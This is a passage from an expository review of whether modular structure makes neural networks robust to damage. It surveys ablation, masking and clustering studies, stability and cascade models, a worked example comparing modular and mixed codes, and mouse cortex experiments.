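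Inverting the mask deletes the module and keeps everything else, which tests whether any other task relied on it. In one experiment, the networks had to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, keeping only the last two digits of each. Each sum had its own input and output units. The table gives accuracy for a feedforward network and for an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory. Random guessing would be correct 1% of the time.

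| Network | Weights kept | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | All | 100% | 100% |
| Feedforward | Module for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | Everything else | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | Module for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | Everything else | 2% | 100% |

Deleting the module for the second sum had the mirror-image effect, so this is a double dissociation in networks that nobody had designed to be modular. The networks had learned addition twice, once for each sum, in two nearly separate sets of weights. When the first set was deleted, the second could still add, but it could not compute the first sum because it was connected to the wrong inputs and outputs. Two copies of a function therefore give redundancy only if the network can use either one for the same task.

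A companion experiment used the same input and output units for addition and multiplication, with an extra input to select the operation. The two tasks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. When Csordás and colleagues kept only the weights for one operation, the feedforward network tended to perform that operation even when the extra input selected the other. The LSTM tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests its two operations were more intertwined. Across both experiments, the location of the inputs and outputs affected weight sharing more than the similarity of the tasks did.

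Image classifiers also had some weights that mattered mainly for one class. Removing these weights sharply reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on the others. Without the weights for "airplane", a network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

One objection to masks is that searching for a mask is itself a kind of training, and may create the module it appears to find. Béna and Goodman point out that a learned mask can extract a high-performing subnetwork even from random weights, but they checked that masks on their trained networks performed much better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in several other popular ways of explaining networks, which give plausible results on networks with random weights. A functional score should therefore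 be compared with the score of an untrained network, just as a structural score should be compared with that of a shuffled one.

### Silencing clusters and random groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the clusters found in a network's graph have any function. They divided image classifiers into 16 clusters, or 32 for the largest networks, by spectral clustering of graphs based on either the weights or the correlations between units' activity. They then split each cluster by layer, silenced each piece, and compared the loss of accuracy with the losses from silencing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. If a piece performs a necessary function that no other group performs, silencing it should reduce accuracy more than silencing a random group.

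They summarized the comparisons in two ways. The Fisher statistic averages the negative logarithm of each piece's percentile among the random groups. It is about 0.98 by chance and higher when unusually many pieces do exceptional damage. The effect measure is the mean of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the damage from silencing a piece and $\mu$ is the average damage from the random groups. It equals 1 when they do equal damage. These are the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network:

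| Network | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

In the large VGG-16 network, removing a typical cluster did roughly one and a half times as much damage as removing a random group. In the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, removing a typical cluster did about half as much damage as removing a random group, but removing a few of the clusters did far more, which raised the Fisher statistic. A network can therefore contain a few specialized clusters among many that are no more specialized than random groups.

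The clusters did not specialize by class. If they had, silencing one would have hurt some classes much more than others, but in most of the networks the damage was spread more evenly over classes than the damage from silencing random groups. There was better evidence that the units of a cluster detect related features. Hod and colleagues generated images to excite all the units of a cluster at once, and in most networks this worked better for clusters than for random groups. Clusters found from weights did about as well on these tests as clusters found from activity, which is encouraging for the purely structural scores.

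### Counting the information that modules exchange

The measures described so far score modules by similarity, by overlap of weights, or by damage. Members of the AI Safety Camp project, whose posts CallumMcDougall (2022) collected in *Selection Theorems*, wanted to measure directly how much information modules send each other. A connection between two units may carry very little information, however precise the signal is. If the receiving unit reacts only to whether the signal is positive, it receives one bit when the signal is positive for half of all inputs, and 0.47 bits on average when the signal is positive for nine inputs in ten.

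Mutual information, the number of bits that one unit's activity reveals about another's, is an obvious but flawed tool for measuring modularity, because units can share information without exchanging any. Suppose a network counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture using two separate modules. Ducks cast shadows, so the activity of one module reveals a good deal about the activity of the other, even though no signal passes between them.

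Subtracting the information that both modules get from the input doesn't solve the problem. Everything in the network follows from the input, so the subtraction would leave nothing, even if one module did a long calculation and sent the result to the other. The project's members therefore proposed an intervention. They would run the network normally and record how often a unit $B$ takes each value. They would then run it again while setting $B$ to values drawn from the same distribution but unrelated to the current input, and record the response of another unit, $C$:

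$$I(B\to C)=\sum_{b,c}P(b)\,P\big(c\mid do(b)\big)\,\log_2\frac{P\big(c\mid do(b)\big)}{P(c)}$$

Here $do(b)$ means that the experimenter forces $B$ to the value $b$, and $P(c)$ is the frequency of $c$ over all the altered runs. In the duck network, forcing a unit in one module has no effect on the other module, so the exchange is zero. If $C$ copies the sign of $B$, and $B$ is positive half the time, the exchange is one bit.

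The proposed score for a whole network is the average exchange between the two sides over all possible splits, divided by the exchange for the split where it is lowest. The score needs a correction for lopsided splits, because a single unit exchanges little with the rest just by being small, but the proposal does not settle on one. Checking every split would be far too slow, although sampling could help. The formula had been tried only on a simple coin-toss thought experiment, and there was no proof that it was the right one. It is still the only measure here designed to exclude both unused connections and correlations that come from a common input.

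### Does modular wiring produce specialization?

Béna and Goodman built their networks of two modules to find out whether structural modularity guarantees functional specialization. Because each module is fully connected inside, Q depends only on the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules that are present:

$$Q=\frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

A fraction of one in a hundred, for example, gives a Q of 0.49. They measured specialization in three ways, each applied to both modules and both digits:

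- Probing. They froze the network and trained a separate one to identify a digit from the output of a single module.
- Ablation. They trained a readout to identify both digits from the two modules together, then silenced one module and measured the loss of accuracy on each digit.
- Correlation. They kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

They rescaled each result so that the baseline is 0 and the maximum is 1, took the difference between the two digits for each module, and combined the differences. Suppose a probe on either module identifies the module's own digit with 95% accuracy and the other digit with 60%. With a chance baseline of 10%, the rescaled values are 0.94 and 0.56, so specialization is 0.39. It would be 1 if the probes identified each module's own digit perfectly and the other digit only at chance.

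Probing can mislead because a module's activity contains much of the original picture, and a capable enough probe can learn to interpret that picture by itself. In Béna and Goodman's earlier version, a retrained readout identified digits very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random. Béna and Goodman solved this by passing the module's output through a bottleneck of only five units, which could convey the digit but little else about the picture.

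All three measures stayed low until the modules were almost disconnected, but the number of connections was not the only thing that mattered:

- Related inputs reduced specialization. When the two digits were often equal, a module that knew one already knew a lot about the other.
- Scarce resources increased it. If both modules received both digits, specialization was much lower, and module size became the main influence. The modules divided the work when each was too small to recognize both digits.
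- A common readout increased it. With separate readouts, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. This is also a division of labour, but the measures missed it because they only tracked which module knew which digit.

The effect of related inputs on modularity may depend on which combinations of values occur, rather than on correlation itself. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations* (2024) finds that a network can represent two variables in separate units even if they are not statistically independent. It can be enough that any value of one variable can occur with any value of the other, even if some pairs are rare.

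Specialization also changed as the network ran. When the modules had many connections between them, specialization dropped as soon as they began to communicate. If the input was noisy, so that each step brought new information, specialization kept falling. The same network can therefore count as functionally modular at one time step but not at a later one, a change that can't be seen from a single score.

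### When the measures disagree

Béna and Goodman's three measures rose and fell together, whereas Lange and colleagues found that theirs gave different divisions of a network into modules. These results are compatible because Béna and Goodman decided in advance which units belonged to which module and used their measures only to score how specialized those modules were. Measures that give similar scores for two given modules may still give different divisions of an ordinary network, where the modules aren't known in advance.

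Even when the division into modules is known, the result can depend on the measure. In the 2021 experiments, Béna and Goodman also trained weight masks and counted how many of the surviving weights lay in each module. By this measure, specialization increased substantially from a Q of about 0.4, while the bottleneck and correlation measures began to rise only at a considerably higher Q. A network with a Q of 0.45 would be partly specialized by the mask measure but hardly at all by the other two.

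Structural and functional measures can give opposite results. Members of the AI Safety Camp project reported in 2022 that a measure based on the size of the weights and one based on derivatives gave very different answers, so that one might find statistically significant modularity where the other found none. They published no figures, so their report shows only that the problem had come up in practice. One possible cause is a unit that never activates. A large weight leading out of it counts fully in a weight graph, but no signal passes along that weight, and if the unit is a ReLU, the derivative through it is zero.

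Downstream measures seem better for studying robustness, because damage matters only if it affects the output. Upstream similarity is still useful for finding possible substitutes, since a unit can replace another only if it receives the same information.

### Damage that single ablations miss

Suppose either of two units is enough to make a network answer "cat". Silencing one changes nothing because the other still works. An experimenter who silences units one at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, even though the network stops answering "cat" when both are silenced. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, methods that change one component and observe the result are predictably biased in this way, because they can miss causes entirely when several are each sufficient.

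A test of pairs can reveal such cases. If $D(A)$ is the damage from silencing unit $A$, the interaction between $A$ and $B$ is

$$D(A,B)-D(A)-D(B)$$

In the example, the interaction equals the entire damage, because removing either unit alone does none. The interaction is negative when the two units are successive links in a chain, since removing either one breaks the chain and removing both does no further damage. It is zero when the units contribute separately. In a modular network, the large interactions should mostly lie within modules.

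Testing pairs of units is often not enough. In the language model that Qin and colleagues damaged, silencing any three of four chosen units did little harm, but silencing all four was catastrophic, so testing every pair and triple would have missed this. A layer of 64 units has 2,016 pairs and 635,376 groups of four, and a large model has far more. Hod and colleagues silenced whole clusters, which captures interactions within each cluster but not between clusters. The second-derivative score of Lange and colleagues covers all pairs with little computation, but it describes only small changes, and other units may compensate only after a large change.

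Ablating single neurons seems to reveal little about where language models store facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. A researcher who silenced one neuron at a time would therefore find most of them dispensable, and might wrongly conclude that the fact was stored elsewhere.

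### Units, weights or directions

Every measure of modularity assumes that the network has been divided into the right basic parts, or nodes. Csordás and colleagues use weights, and Saha and colleagues found a double dissociation in directions of activity that hardly appeared in any grouping of units. Most other studies use units. In language models, these are usually the hidden units, called neurons, of the MLP blocks, which are feedforward layers that alternate with attention.

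For years, many researchers doubted that neurons were suitable nodes because a single neuron often responded to apparently unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. If so, a neuron would belong to several functional modules, and no grouping of neurons could separate those modules.

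In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this view rested on misread evidence. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one job when positive and another when negative has two poles with one job each. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

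Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the writer of the Gospel of John. Judged by what activates it, the neuron does two unrelated jobs, even though its effect is the same in both contexts. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Part of the earlier evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts therefore resulted from measuring what activates them instead of what they add to the output.

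According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

Researchers also disagree about how many neurons matter at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in a mixture of experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger models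 have many more neurons.

Neurons that each have a clear function would be good nodes for a graph, but they wouldn't by themselves make the network modular. A neuron can have one clear function and still store a fact jointly with many others.

For robustness experiments, a practical choice of node is whatever the perturbation affects. If hardware faults or pruning remove units, the relevant modules are groups of units. If faults flip bits in individual weights, the masks of Csordás and colleagues are a closer match. A division that exists only between directions may help people understand a network, but it gives little protection against losing a unit that contributes to all of those directions.

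### The circularity problem

Béna and Goodman list separate modifiability among the properties of a functional module, meaning that damage to one module should not affect the functioning of another, and they base their ablation measure on it. The definition is sensible, but it complicates testing whether modularity makes networks robust. If a network counts as modular because damage to one part spares the others, then modular networks limit the spread of damage by definition. An experiment that scored modularity this way and found that modular networks limited damage better would be circular. The inverted masks of Csordás and colleagues have the same limitation.

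Another ablation measure, used by Hod and colleagues, makes modular networks fragile by definition rather than robust. A cluster counts as important if silencing it does more damage than silencing a random group of units. A network with many important clusters must therefore be more fragile when it loses one of them.

Identifying modules with one set of inputs and testing them with another doesn't solve this, because the definition still guarantees the result. Researchers should still use separate inputs, because chance patterns in the first set would otherwise inflate the result. Méloux and colleagues recall that in neuroscience, analyses that were not independent produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

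An informative test of whether modularity makes a network robust needs a measure of modularity that doesn't use the damage it is supposed to predict. Researchers can measure modularity from the weights or the activity before damaging the network. They can impose modules during training and compare the network with a monolithic one of equal size and accuracy. Or they can use ablation to identify the modules and then test a different perturbation, such as noise or adversarial inputs, whose effect doesn't follow from how the modules were defined.

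A network that counts as modular because it confines damage to one module may still perform badly once damaged. Suppose Béna and Goodman's two modules were perfectly specialized and one of them failed. The other would still recognize its own digit, so the damage would be confined. But the task is to report one digit or the other depending on whether both are odd or both are even, and the surviving module would no longer receive information about the other digit. If it always reported its own digit, it would be right about half the time.

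## Why might modularity help, and why might it hurt?

The main argument for modularity is that if modules interact only weakly, a disturbance in one should barely reach the others. The main argument against it is that a specialized module may have no substitute, so the network loses a whole function when that module fails. Both arguments come largely from biology, physics and engineering, and some of the best-known results behind them are not about trained networks with damaged units.

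### Simon's watchmakers

Simon (1962) made the classic case for modular design in *The Architecture of Complexity*, with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have 1,000 parts each, and both men often stop work to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger piece, and joins ten of the larger pieces into a watch. Each watch therefore takes him 111 small assembly jobs, and an interruption undoes only the current one.

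Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added. Tempus finishes a watch with probability $0.99^{1000}$, which Simon gives as 44 times in a million attempts. Hora finishes a subassembly with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about nine times in ten. Simon also estimates that a failed attempt costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about 5. The ratio of their working times is then

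$$\frac{1}{111}\times\frac{100}{5}\times\frac{0.99^{10}}{0.99^{1000}}\approx 4{,}000$$

This is about twice the correct figure, because it is based on Hora adding five parts per attempt, although most attempts run to all ten. The expected number of steps needed to add $n$ parts without an interruption is $(0.99^{-n}-1)/0.01$. That gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, a ratio of roughly 2,000. Simon warns against taking the number seriously, because the model's assumptions aren't realistic.

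The calculation is about interruptions during assembly, not damage to a finished watch. If a gear breaks, Hora's watch stops just as Tempus's does, although Hora may find it easier to repair. Simon used the parable to argue that complex organisms evolve faster when there are stable intermediate forms. It supports the idea that modular neural networks are easier to build or modify, but it isn't evidence about how well they work with units missing.

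### Does a disturbance die away?

A more direct version of the containment argument appears in Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, a review which holds that modules make a system robust by limiting how far a perturbation spreads. One way to test this is to disturb a recurrent network slightly and see whether it settles down again. Let $x_i$ be the distance of unit $i$'s activity from its resting value. For small disturbances,

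$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_j J_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the effect of unit $j$ on unit $i$. The disturbance dies away if every eigenvalue of the matrix $J$ has a negative real part. Take two units that each return to rest at rate 1 and excite each other with strength $a$. The eigenvalues are $-1+a$ and $-1-a$, so a disturbance fades if $a$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

Variano, McCoy and Lipson (2004) used simulated evolution to search for stable networks of this kind. According to Lorenz and colleagues, a network's fitness was the number of its eigenvalues with a negative real part. As fitness rose, the networks developed modules within modules, and this structure made them more robust. The simulation did not select for modularity directly, so the result is good evidence that modules can help.

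Modules don't always help, though. In *Modular networks emerge from multiconstraint optimization*, Pan and Sinha divided random networks of 256 units into more and more modules joined by single connections, while keeping the total number of connections fixed. The networks became less stable, because one unstable module is enough to make the whole network unstable. If each module had a 90% chance of being stable, for example, a network of four nearly separate modules would have only a 66% chance.

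Pan and Sinha got the opposite result for networks dominated by a single hub, where modularity helps because it breaks up the hub. In a star, where every connection runs to the hub, the largest eigenvalue grows with the square root of the number of units. If all connections have strength 1, splitting a star of 256 units into four stars of 64, joined at their hubs, therefore cuts the network's contribution to that eigenvalue from about 16 to about 8. But in *Modular networks with hierarchical organization* (2009), Pan and Sinha found that adding modularity, or more levels of modules within modules, tended to make instability more likely.

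That seems to contradict Smith, Puzio and Bergman (2014), who concluded in *Hierarchical Network Structure Promotes Dynamical Robustness* that the most hierarchical networks are the most robust. But the two groups mean different things by "hierarchy". For Smith and colleagues, a module is a largest possible set of units that can all influence one another, directly or through other units. Connections between two modules can run in only one direction, since otherwise the two would count as one module. A disturbance that leaves a module through these connections can never come back, so changing their strength doesn't change the eigenvalues. In the most hierarchical network, the units form a strict order and each influences only later ones, so every unit is its own module and the network is feedforward.

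So this result supports one-way signalling more than modularity as measured by Newman's Q. It also doesn't distinguish a modular image classifier from a monolithic one, because both are feedforward and stable in this sense. *Modularity of biological systems* uses the same definition of a module for simplified gene networks, in which every gene is either on or off, and reports that networks with several modules are more robust. That extends the argument to nonlinear systems, but not to systems whose modules exchange signals in both directions.

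Stability also guarantees only that a disturbance eventually fades, and the disturbance can grow first. Suppose one unit drives a second with strength 50, the second has no connection back to the first, and each decays to rest at rate 1. Both eigenvalues are −1, so the pair is stable, but pushing the first unit by 1 drives the second up to about 18 before it recovers. A network that must produce its output before the disturbance fades would benefit little from being stable.

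Whether modules protect a network also depends on timing. *Modularity and the spread of perturbations in complex dynamical systems* (Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha, 2015) looks for the groups of variables that best constrain the spread of a perturbation. Its method separates fast spread within modules from slow spread between them. Slow spread protects a network that produces its output or recovers before the disturbance reaches other modules. A recurrent network that runs for thousands of steps may not do either in time. The method also defines modules by how well they contain perturbations, so the circularity problem applies here too.

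### Cascades and the right amount of coupling

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found a case where weak coupling between modules is better than none. They simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each, as a model of neighbouring power grids. Every node had three connections inside its own network and, with probability $p$, one connection to the other network.

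The simulation dropped grains of load on random nodes. A node that held as many grains as it had connections toppled and passed one grain to each neighbour, which could make the neighbour topple too. Each grain had a 1% chance of vanishing as it moved, so that load didn't build up forever. Most cascades were small, but some toppled more than half of a network's nodes.

As $p$ rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance of such a large cascade in either network fell by about 70%, but it increased again as $p$ rose further. A few connections between the networks let an overloaded network shed load into its neighbour, which usually absorbs it. With more connections, cascades that start in the neighbour spread into the first network, and load that the first network shed can return. Each added connection also lets the system hold more load, which feeds larger cascades.

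The best coupling depended on what the researchers wanted to prevent:

- Small cascades, of up to 51 topplings, became steadily more common as $p$ rose, so isolation was best.
- Medium cascades, of 100 to 150 topplings, were most common near $p=0.05$. From there, removing all the connections or adding many more would both help.
- The largest cascades across both networks together grew with $p$. This was mainly due to the extra capacity: when the researchers moved existing connections instead of adding new ones, the largest cascades barely changed.

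The optimal $p$ also differed between two unequal networks. The largest cascades were rarest at $p\approx0.05$ in the network whose nodes had three internal connections and at $p\approx0.3$ in the one whose nodes had four.

"Intermediate" coupling is still very weak here. At $p=0.075$, about 98% of the connections lie inside the two networks, giving a Q of 0.48 out of a maximum of 0.5. The exact optimum is probably meaningless for a trained neural network, because activations aren't a fixed amount of load that builds up and moves on. But a neighbouring module in a neural network may also absorb a disturbance as well as pass one on, so cutting every connection between modules could be a mistake.

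### What a network can lose by being modular

A network can confine damage to one module and still lose that module's function, as the two-digit task showed. In a monolithic network, many units contribute a little to every function, so no function depends on a single module.

The connections between modules are another weak point because there are few of them. In the eight-unit network from the start, losing unit 4 or unit 5 ends all communication between the groups, even though seven units still work. Similarly, Bagrow, Lehmann and Ahn (2011), in *Robustness and modular structure in networks*, showed that in large networks with overlapping modules, random failures can uncouple the modules long before the network as a whole falls apart. A test that checks only whether most nodes remain connected would not detect this.

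Modularity may also reduce performance before any damage happens. Lorenz and colleagues point out that modular solutions are a tiny fraction of all possible solutions, and that the best solution is often not among them. They describe experiments in which Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits and neural networks. With a fixed goal, modules didn't appear, and networks that started out modular soon lost their modularity. Modules did appear when the goal kept changing but its subgoals stayed the same. If forcing a network to be modular makes it less accurate, it has to lose less accuracy under damage than a non-modular network to end up equally accurate.

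### Redundancy is a separate property

Much of the disagreement about modularity and robustness comes from treating modularity and redundancy as one thing, though a network can have either without the other. *Towards an engineering theory of evolution* distinguishes them, and counts parts as redundant if they repeat or can replace one another. Salatiello likewise lists adding redundant modules as something an engineer can do with a modular system, not as something that comes with modularity.

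| | Modular | Not modular |
|---|---|---|
| **Not redundant** | Each job has one module and no spare units. Losing a unit harms that job and spares the rest. | Every unit is needed for every job. Losing one harms them all. |
| **Redundant** | Each job has duplicate modules, or spare units inside its module. Losing a unit slightly harms one job or none. | Each job uses many more units than it needs. Losing one slightly harms every job. |

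The type of redundancy also matters. Exact duplicates can only stand in for each other. Biologists use the term degeneracy for different parts with partly overlapping abilities. For example, part A might do jobs 1 and 2, while part B can do jobs 2 and 3. If job 1 needs help, A can move over to it while B covers job 2, so B supports a job it can't do itself. *Networked buffering* attributes the unusual robustness of some models of genes and proteins to this kind of indirect help, and reports that pure duplicates don't provide it. The overlaps that make this help possible also blur the borders between modules, so they can lower a modularity score.

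### Four signals in forty units

A small linear example shows the effect of modularity when redundancy is held equal. A network carries four independent signals, $s_1$ to $s_4$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. It has 40 units, ten times as many as it needs. A readout recovers the signals from the units, and its weights stay fixed when some units are silenced. Damage is the expected squared error, summed over the four outputs.

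In the modular code, the units form four blocks of ten. Each unit in block $k$ holds $s_k$, and output $k$ is the average of its block. In the mixed code, every unit holds a sum of all four signals with plus or minus signs:

$$u_i=\sum_{k=1}^{4}v_{ik}s_k,\qquad v_{ik}=\pm1,\qquad \hat s_k=\frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}v_{ik}u_i$$

The signs are orthogonal, meaning that for any two signals the products $v_{ik}v_{il}$ sum to zero over the 40 units. So the other three signals cancel in each output, and the readout recovers all four exactly.

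Silencing one unit in the modular code removes a tenth of one output's signal, so that output has an expected squared error of $(1/10)^2=0.01$. The other outputs have no error. In the mixed code, silencing one unit removes $v_{ik}u_i/40$ from every output. Since $u_i$ is a sum of four independent signals, its variance is 4, and each output has an expected squared error of $4/1600=0.0025$. The total over four outputs is 0.01, the same as in the modular code.

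With only four units and no redundancy, losing one unit would cause an error of 1.0 in either code. Tenfold redundancy makes that error a hundred times smaller. Modularity affects only whether the error falls on one output or is spread across all four.

Next, we silence ten units at random. If $n_k$ of them belong to block $k$, output $k$ shrinks by a fraction $n_k/10$, so the total error of the modular code is $\sum_k(n_k/10)^2$. Each $n_k$ has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.44, so its expected square is $2.5^2+1.44=7.69$. The expected total error is $4\times7.69/100$, or about 0.31.

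For the mixed code, define the overlap of two units as $P_{ij}=\frac{1}{40}\sum_k v_{ik}v_{jk}$. The total error is the sum of $P_{ij}^2$ over all ordered pairs of silenced units, including each unit paired with itself:

- A unit's overlap with itself is 4/40 = 0.1, so the ten silenced units contribute $10\times0.01=0.1$.
- Over the whole network, the squared overlaps of different units add up to 3.6. Ten random units contain 90 of the 1,560 ordered pairs, so they contribute $3.6\times90/1560=0.21$ on average.

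The total is again 0.31. The figure of 3.6 comes from a formula in Bodmann and Paulsen's *Frames, Graphs and Erasures*, a mathematical study of codes that lose some of their components. For $n$ equally strong units that represent $k$ signals equally well, the squared overlaps of different units must add up to $(nk-k^2)/n$. With 40 units and four signals, that is 144/40, or 3.6, for any arrangement of the signals. The same formula applies to the modular code, so the two results had to agree.

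Most of this error comes from incorrect scaling, not lost information. The readout is designed for 40 units but receives signals from only 30, so each output is on average a quarter too small. Multiplying the outputs by 4/3 would reduce the expected error to about 0.10 in both codes. A designer who knows how likely each unit is to fail can also choose a readout that accounts for those probabilities. *The structure of optimal dual frames for probabilistic erasures under Hilbert–Schmidt norm* (2026), which uses the same measure of error, derives conditions under which the ordinary readout is already the best choice.

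### Random and targeted damage

The codes differ when the ten lost units are not random. Silencing one whole block of the modular code destroys its signal and causes a loss of 1.0, all in one output. Silencing ten units of the mixed code causes a loss of about 0.31 on average. The chance that ten random units make up one of the four blocks is about 1 in 212 million, but an attacker who knows where the modules are can silence a whole block every time.

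Mixing doesn't automatically protect against an attacker, however. The simplest mixed code repeats each of four sign patterns ten times. An attacker who silences all ten units with the same pattern removes one combination of the signals completely. The total error is again 1.0, though each output has only a quarter of it. Eight patterns are possible if a pattern and its exact opposite count as one, and a code that uses each of them five times limits the error from the worst loss of ten units to 0.63. The protection comes from the variety of the mixtures, so a network that mixes its signals in only a few ways would have little of it.

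Variety helps even more if the network can compute a new readout after the damage, which Bodmann and Paulsen treat as the alternative to keeping the old one. Without noise, the new readout recovers all four signals exactly as long as the surviving units still determine them. With the modular code, this is possible after the loss of any nine units but not always after the loss of ten, while with the eight-pattern code it is possible after the loss of any 19.

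A code that does best in the worst case can do poorly on average. Bodmann and Paulsen prove this for the loss of two units, using a different measure of error, the largest possible for any signal of a given size. A code whose overlaps are all equally large, where one exists, has the smallest possible error for the worst pair. But it has the largest root-mean-square error over random pairs among codes with equally strong units. The modular code is as good as any by that average. Its error is 0.2 if both lost units come from the same block and 0.1 otherwise, and most random pairs come from different blocks.

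Real damage often falls between random and targeted. A stroke kills neighbouring neurons, and a failed chip disables every unit stored on it. If a module occupies a single patch of tissue or a single chip, one accident can remove all of it. Engineers can avoid this by spreading each module over several chips. In the modular code, if a chip holding three units from each of two blocks and two from each of the others failed, performance would fall by 0.26, slightly less than if ten random units failed.

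### Where a real advantage could come from

In this example, modularity changes how random damage is spread across the outputs but not the expected total damage. A general advantage must come from something the example leaves out, and nonlinearity is the most obvious candidate. One useless output and four slightly wrong ones can have comparable squared error, but in many tasks one of these failures is worse than the other.

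Suppose an output is useful only if its error stays below some tolerance, the signals follow a bell curve, and the modular code loses one whole block while the mixed code loses ten typical units. The modular code keeps three perfect outputs, while all four outputs of the mixed code are off by about 0.28. With a tolerance of 0.1, the modular code is better, because only about one of the mixed outputs would still be useful. With a tolerance of 0.5, the mixed code is better, because all four of its outputs would usually still be useful. Which code is more robust to the same damage therefore depends on the task.

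The example also has only one layer, so an error can't spread between units before it reaches the output. Errors can spread in a deep or recurrent network, and nonlinear units may amplify them. By containing errors, modules could then reduce the total damage as well as change where it occurs. Modules may also tolerate noise better because a mixed code must cancel three unwanted signals in every output, and small changes to its weights disrupt that cancellation.

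Duplicate modules can help if the network can select between them. If each block of ten units is split into two modules of five and one module fails, a readout that still averages all ten units loses half of that block's signal, which gives an error of 0.25. A gate that detects the silent module and reads only the other one brings the error back to zero.

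## Do modular networks keep working when units are silenced or removed?

Redundancy protects a network only if the spare units still work after the damage, and modularity can affect whether they do. The most detailed evidence comes from mice that hold the same short-term memory in two places in the brain.

### Silencing half of a memory

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, trained mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait 1.7 seconds, and then lick left or right for water. During the wait, the mice had to remember which way to lick. Neurons in a frontal region called the anterior lateral motor cortex carry this memory. Some fire more before a left lick, others before a right lick. Each hemisphere has its own copy of the region, and the researchers could predict the coming lick from the activity of either copy.

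They then silenced the region in one hemisphere for the first 0.8 seconds of the wait, using laser light to excite neurons that inhibit their neighbours. They recorded from both hemispheres throughout, with an average of 71 neurons in each. They measured how strongly a hemisphere held the memory by its selectivity, the difference in firing rate between the two kinds of trial.

On average, the memory largely came back. By the end of the wait, selectivity was 2.24 spikes per second, compared with 2.87 in undisturbed trials. The mice chose correctly 77.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% in undisturbed trials. When the researchers silenced both hemispheres, selectivity disappeared from both and did not return.

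The average conceals large differences between sessions. In some, each hemisphere kept its selectivity while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also erased the memory in the right, although silencing the right had little effect on the left. Chen and colleagues scored each hemisphere with a modularity index:

$$\text{modularity}=\frac{\text{selectivity while the other hemisphere is silent}}{\text{selectivity at the same time in undisturbed trials}}$$

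A hemisphere whose selectivity falls from its normal 2.5 spikes per second to 2 has an index of 0.8. The index measures functional modularity.

Mice recovered better when the unsilenced hemisphere had a higher index. Across mice, the index had a correlation of 0.71 with selectivity at the end of the wait and 0.59 with the accuracy of their choices. Between sessions with the same mouse, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.54.

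Redundancy alone did not protect the memory. In the lopsided sessions, both hemispheres held the memory, but silencing the left one erased it from both.

The imbalance seems to have come from the task. The pole touched the right whiskers, which send their signals to the left hemisphere. When the researchers trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere became dominant. The modularity of these networks therefore depends on what the animal has learned as well as on its anatomy.

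### State-dependent gating

The intact hemisphere has to be nearly independent of the silenced one, or it will lose the memory too. But the silenced hemisphere can regain the memory only if the intact one strongly influences it. The same connections between the hemispheres can allow both if their influence depends on the state of the hemisphere that receives the signal, which Chen and colleagues call state-dependent gating.

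They first looked for it in trials without any silencing. Let $x_t$ be the strength of the choice signal in one hemisphere at time $t$, and let $y_t$ be its strength in the other. In simplified form, their model is

$$x_{t+1}=\alpha\,x_t+\beta(z_t)\,y_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the influence of the receiving hemisphere's own past and $\beta$ is the influence of the other hemisphere. The state $z_t$ indicates whether the receiving hemisphere's signal is strong or weak, and $\beta$ can, but need not, differ between the two states. In nearly every session, $\beta$ was smaller when the receiving hemisphere's signal was strong.

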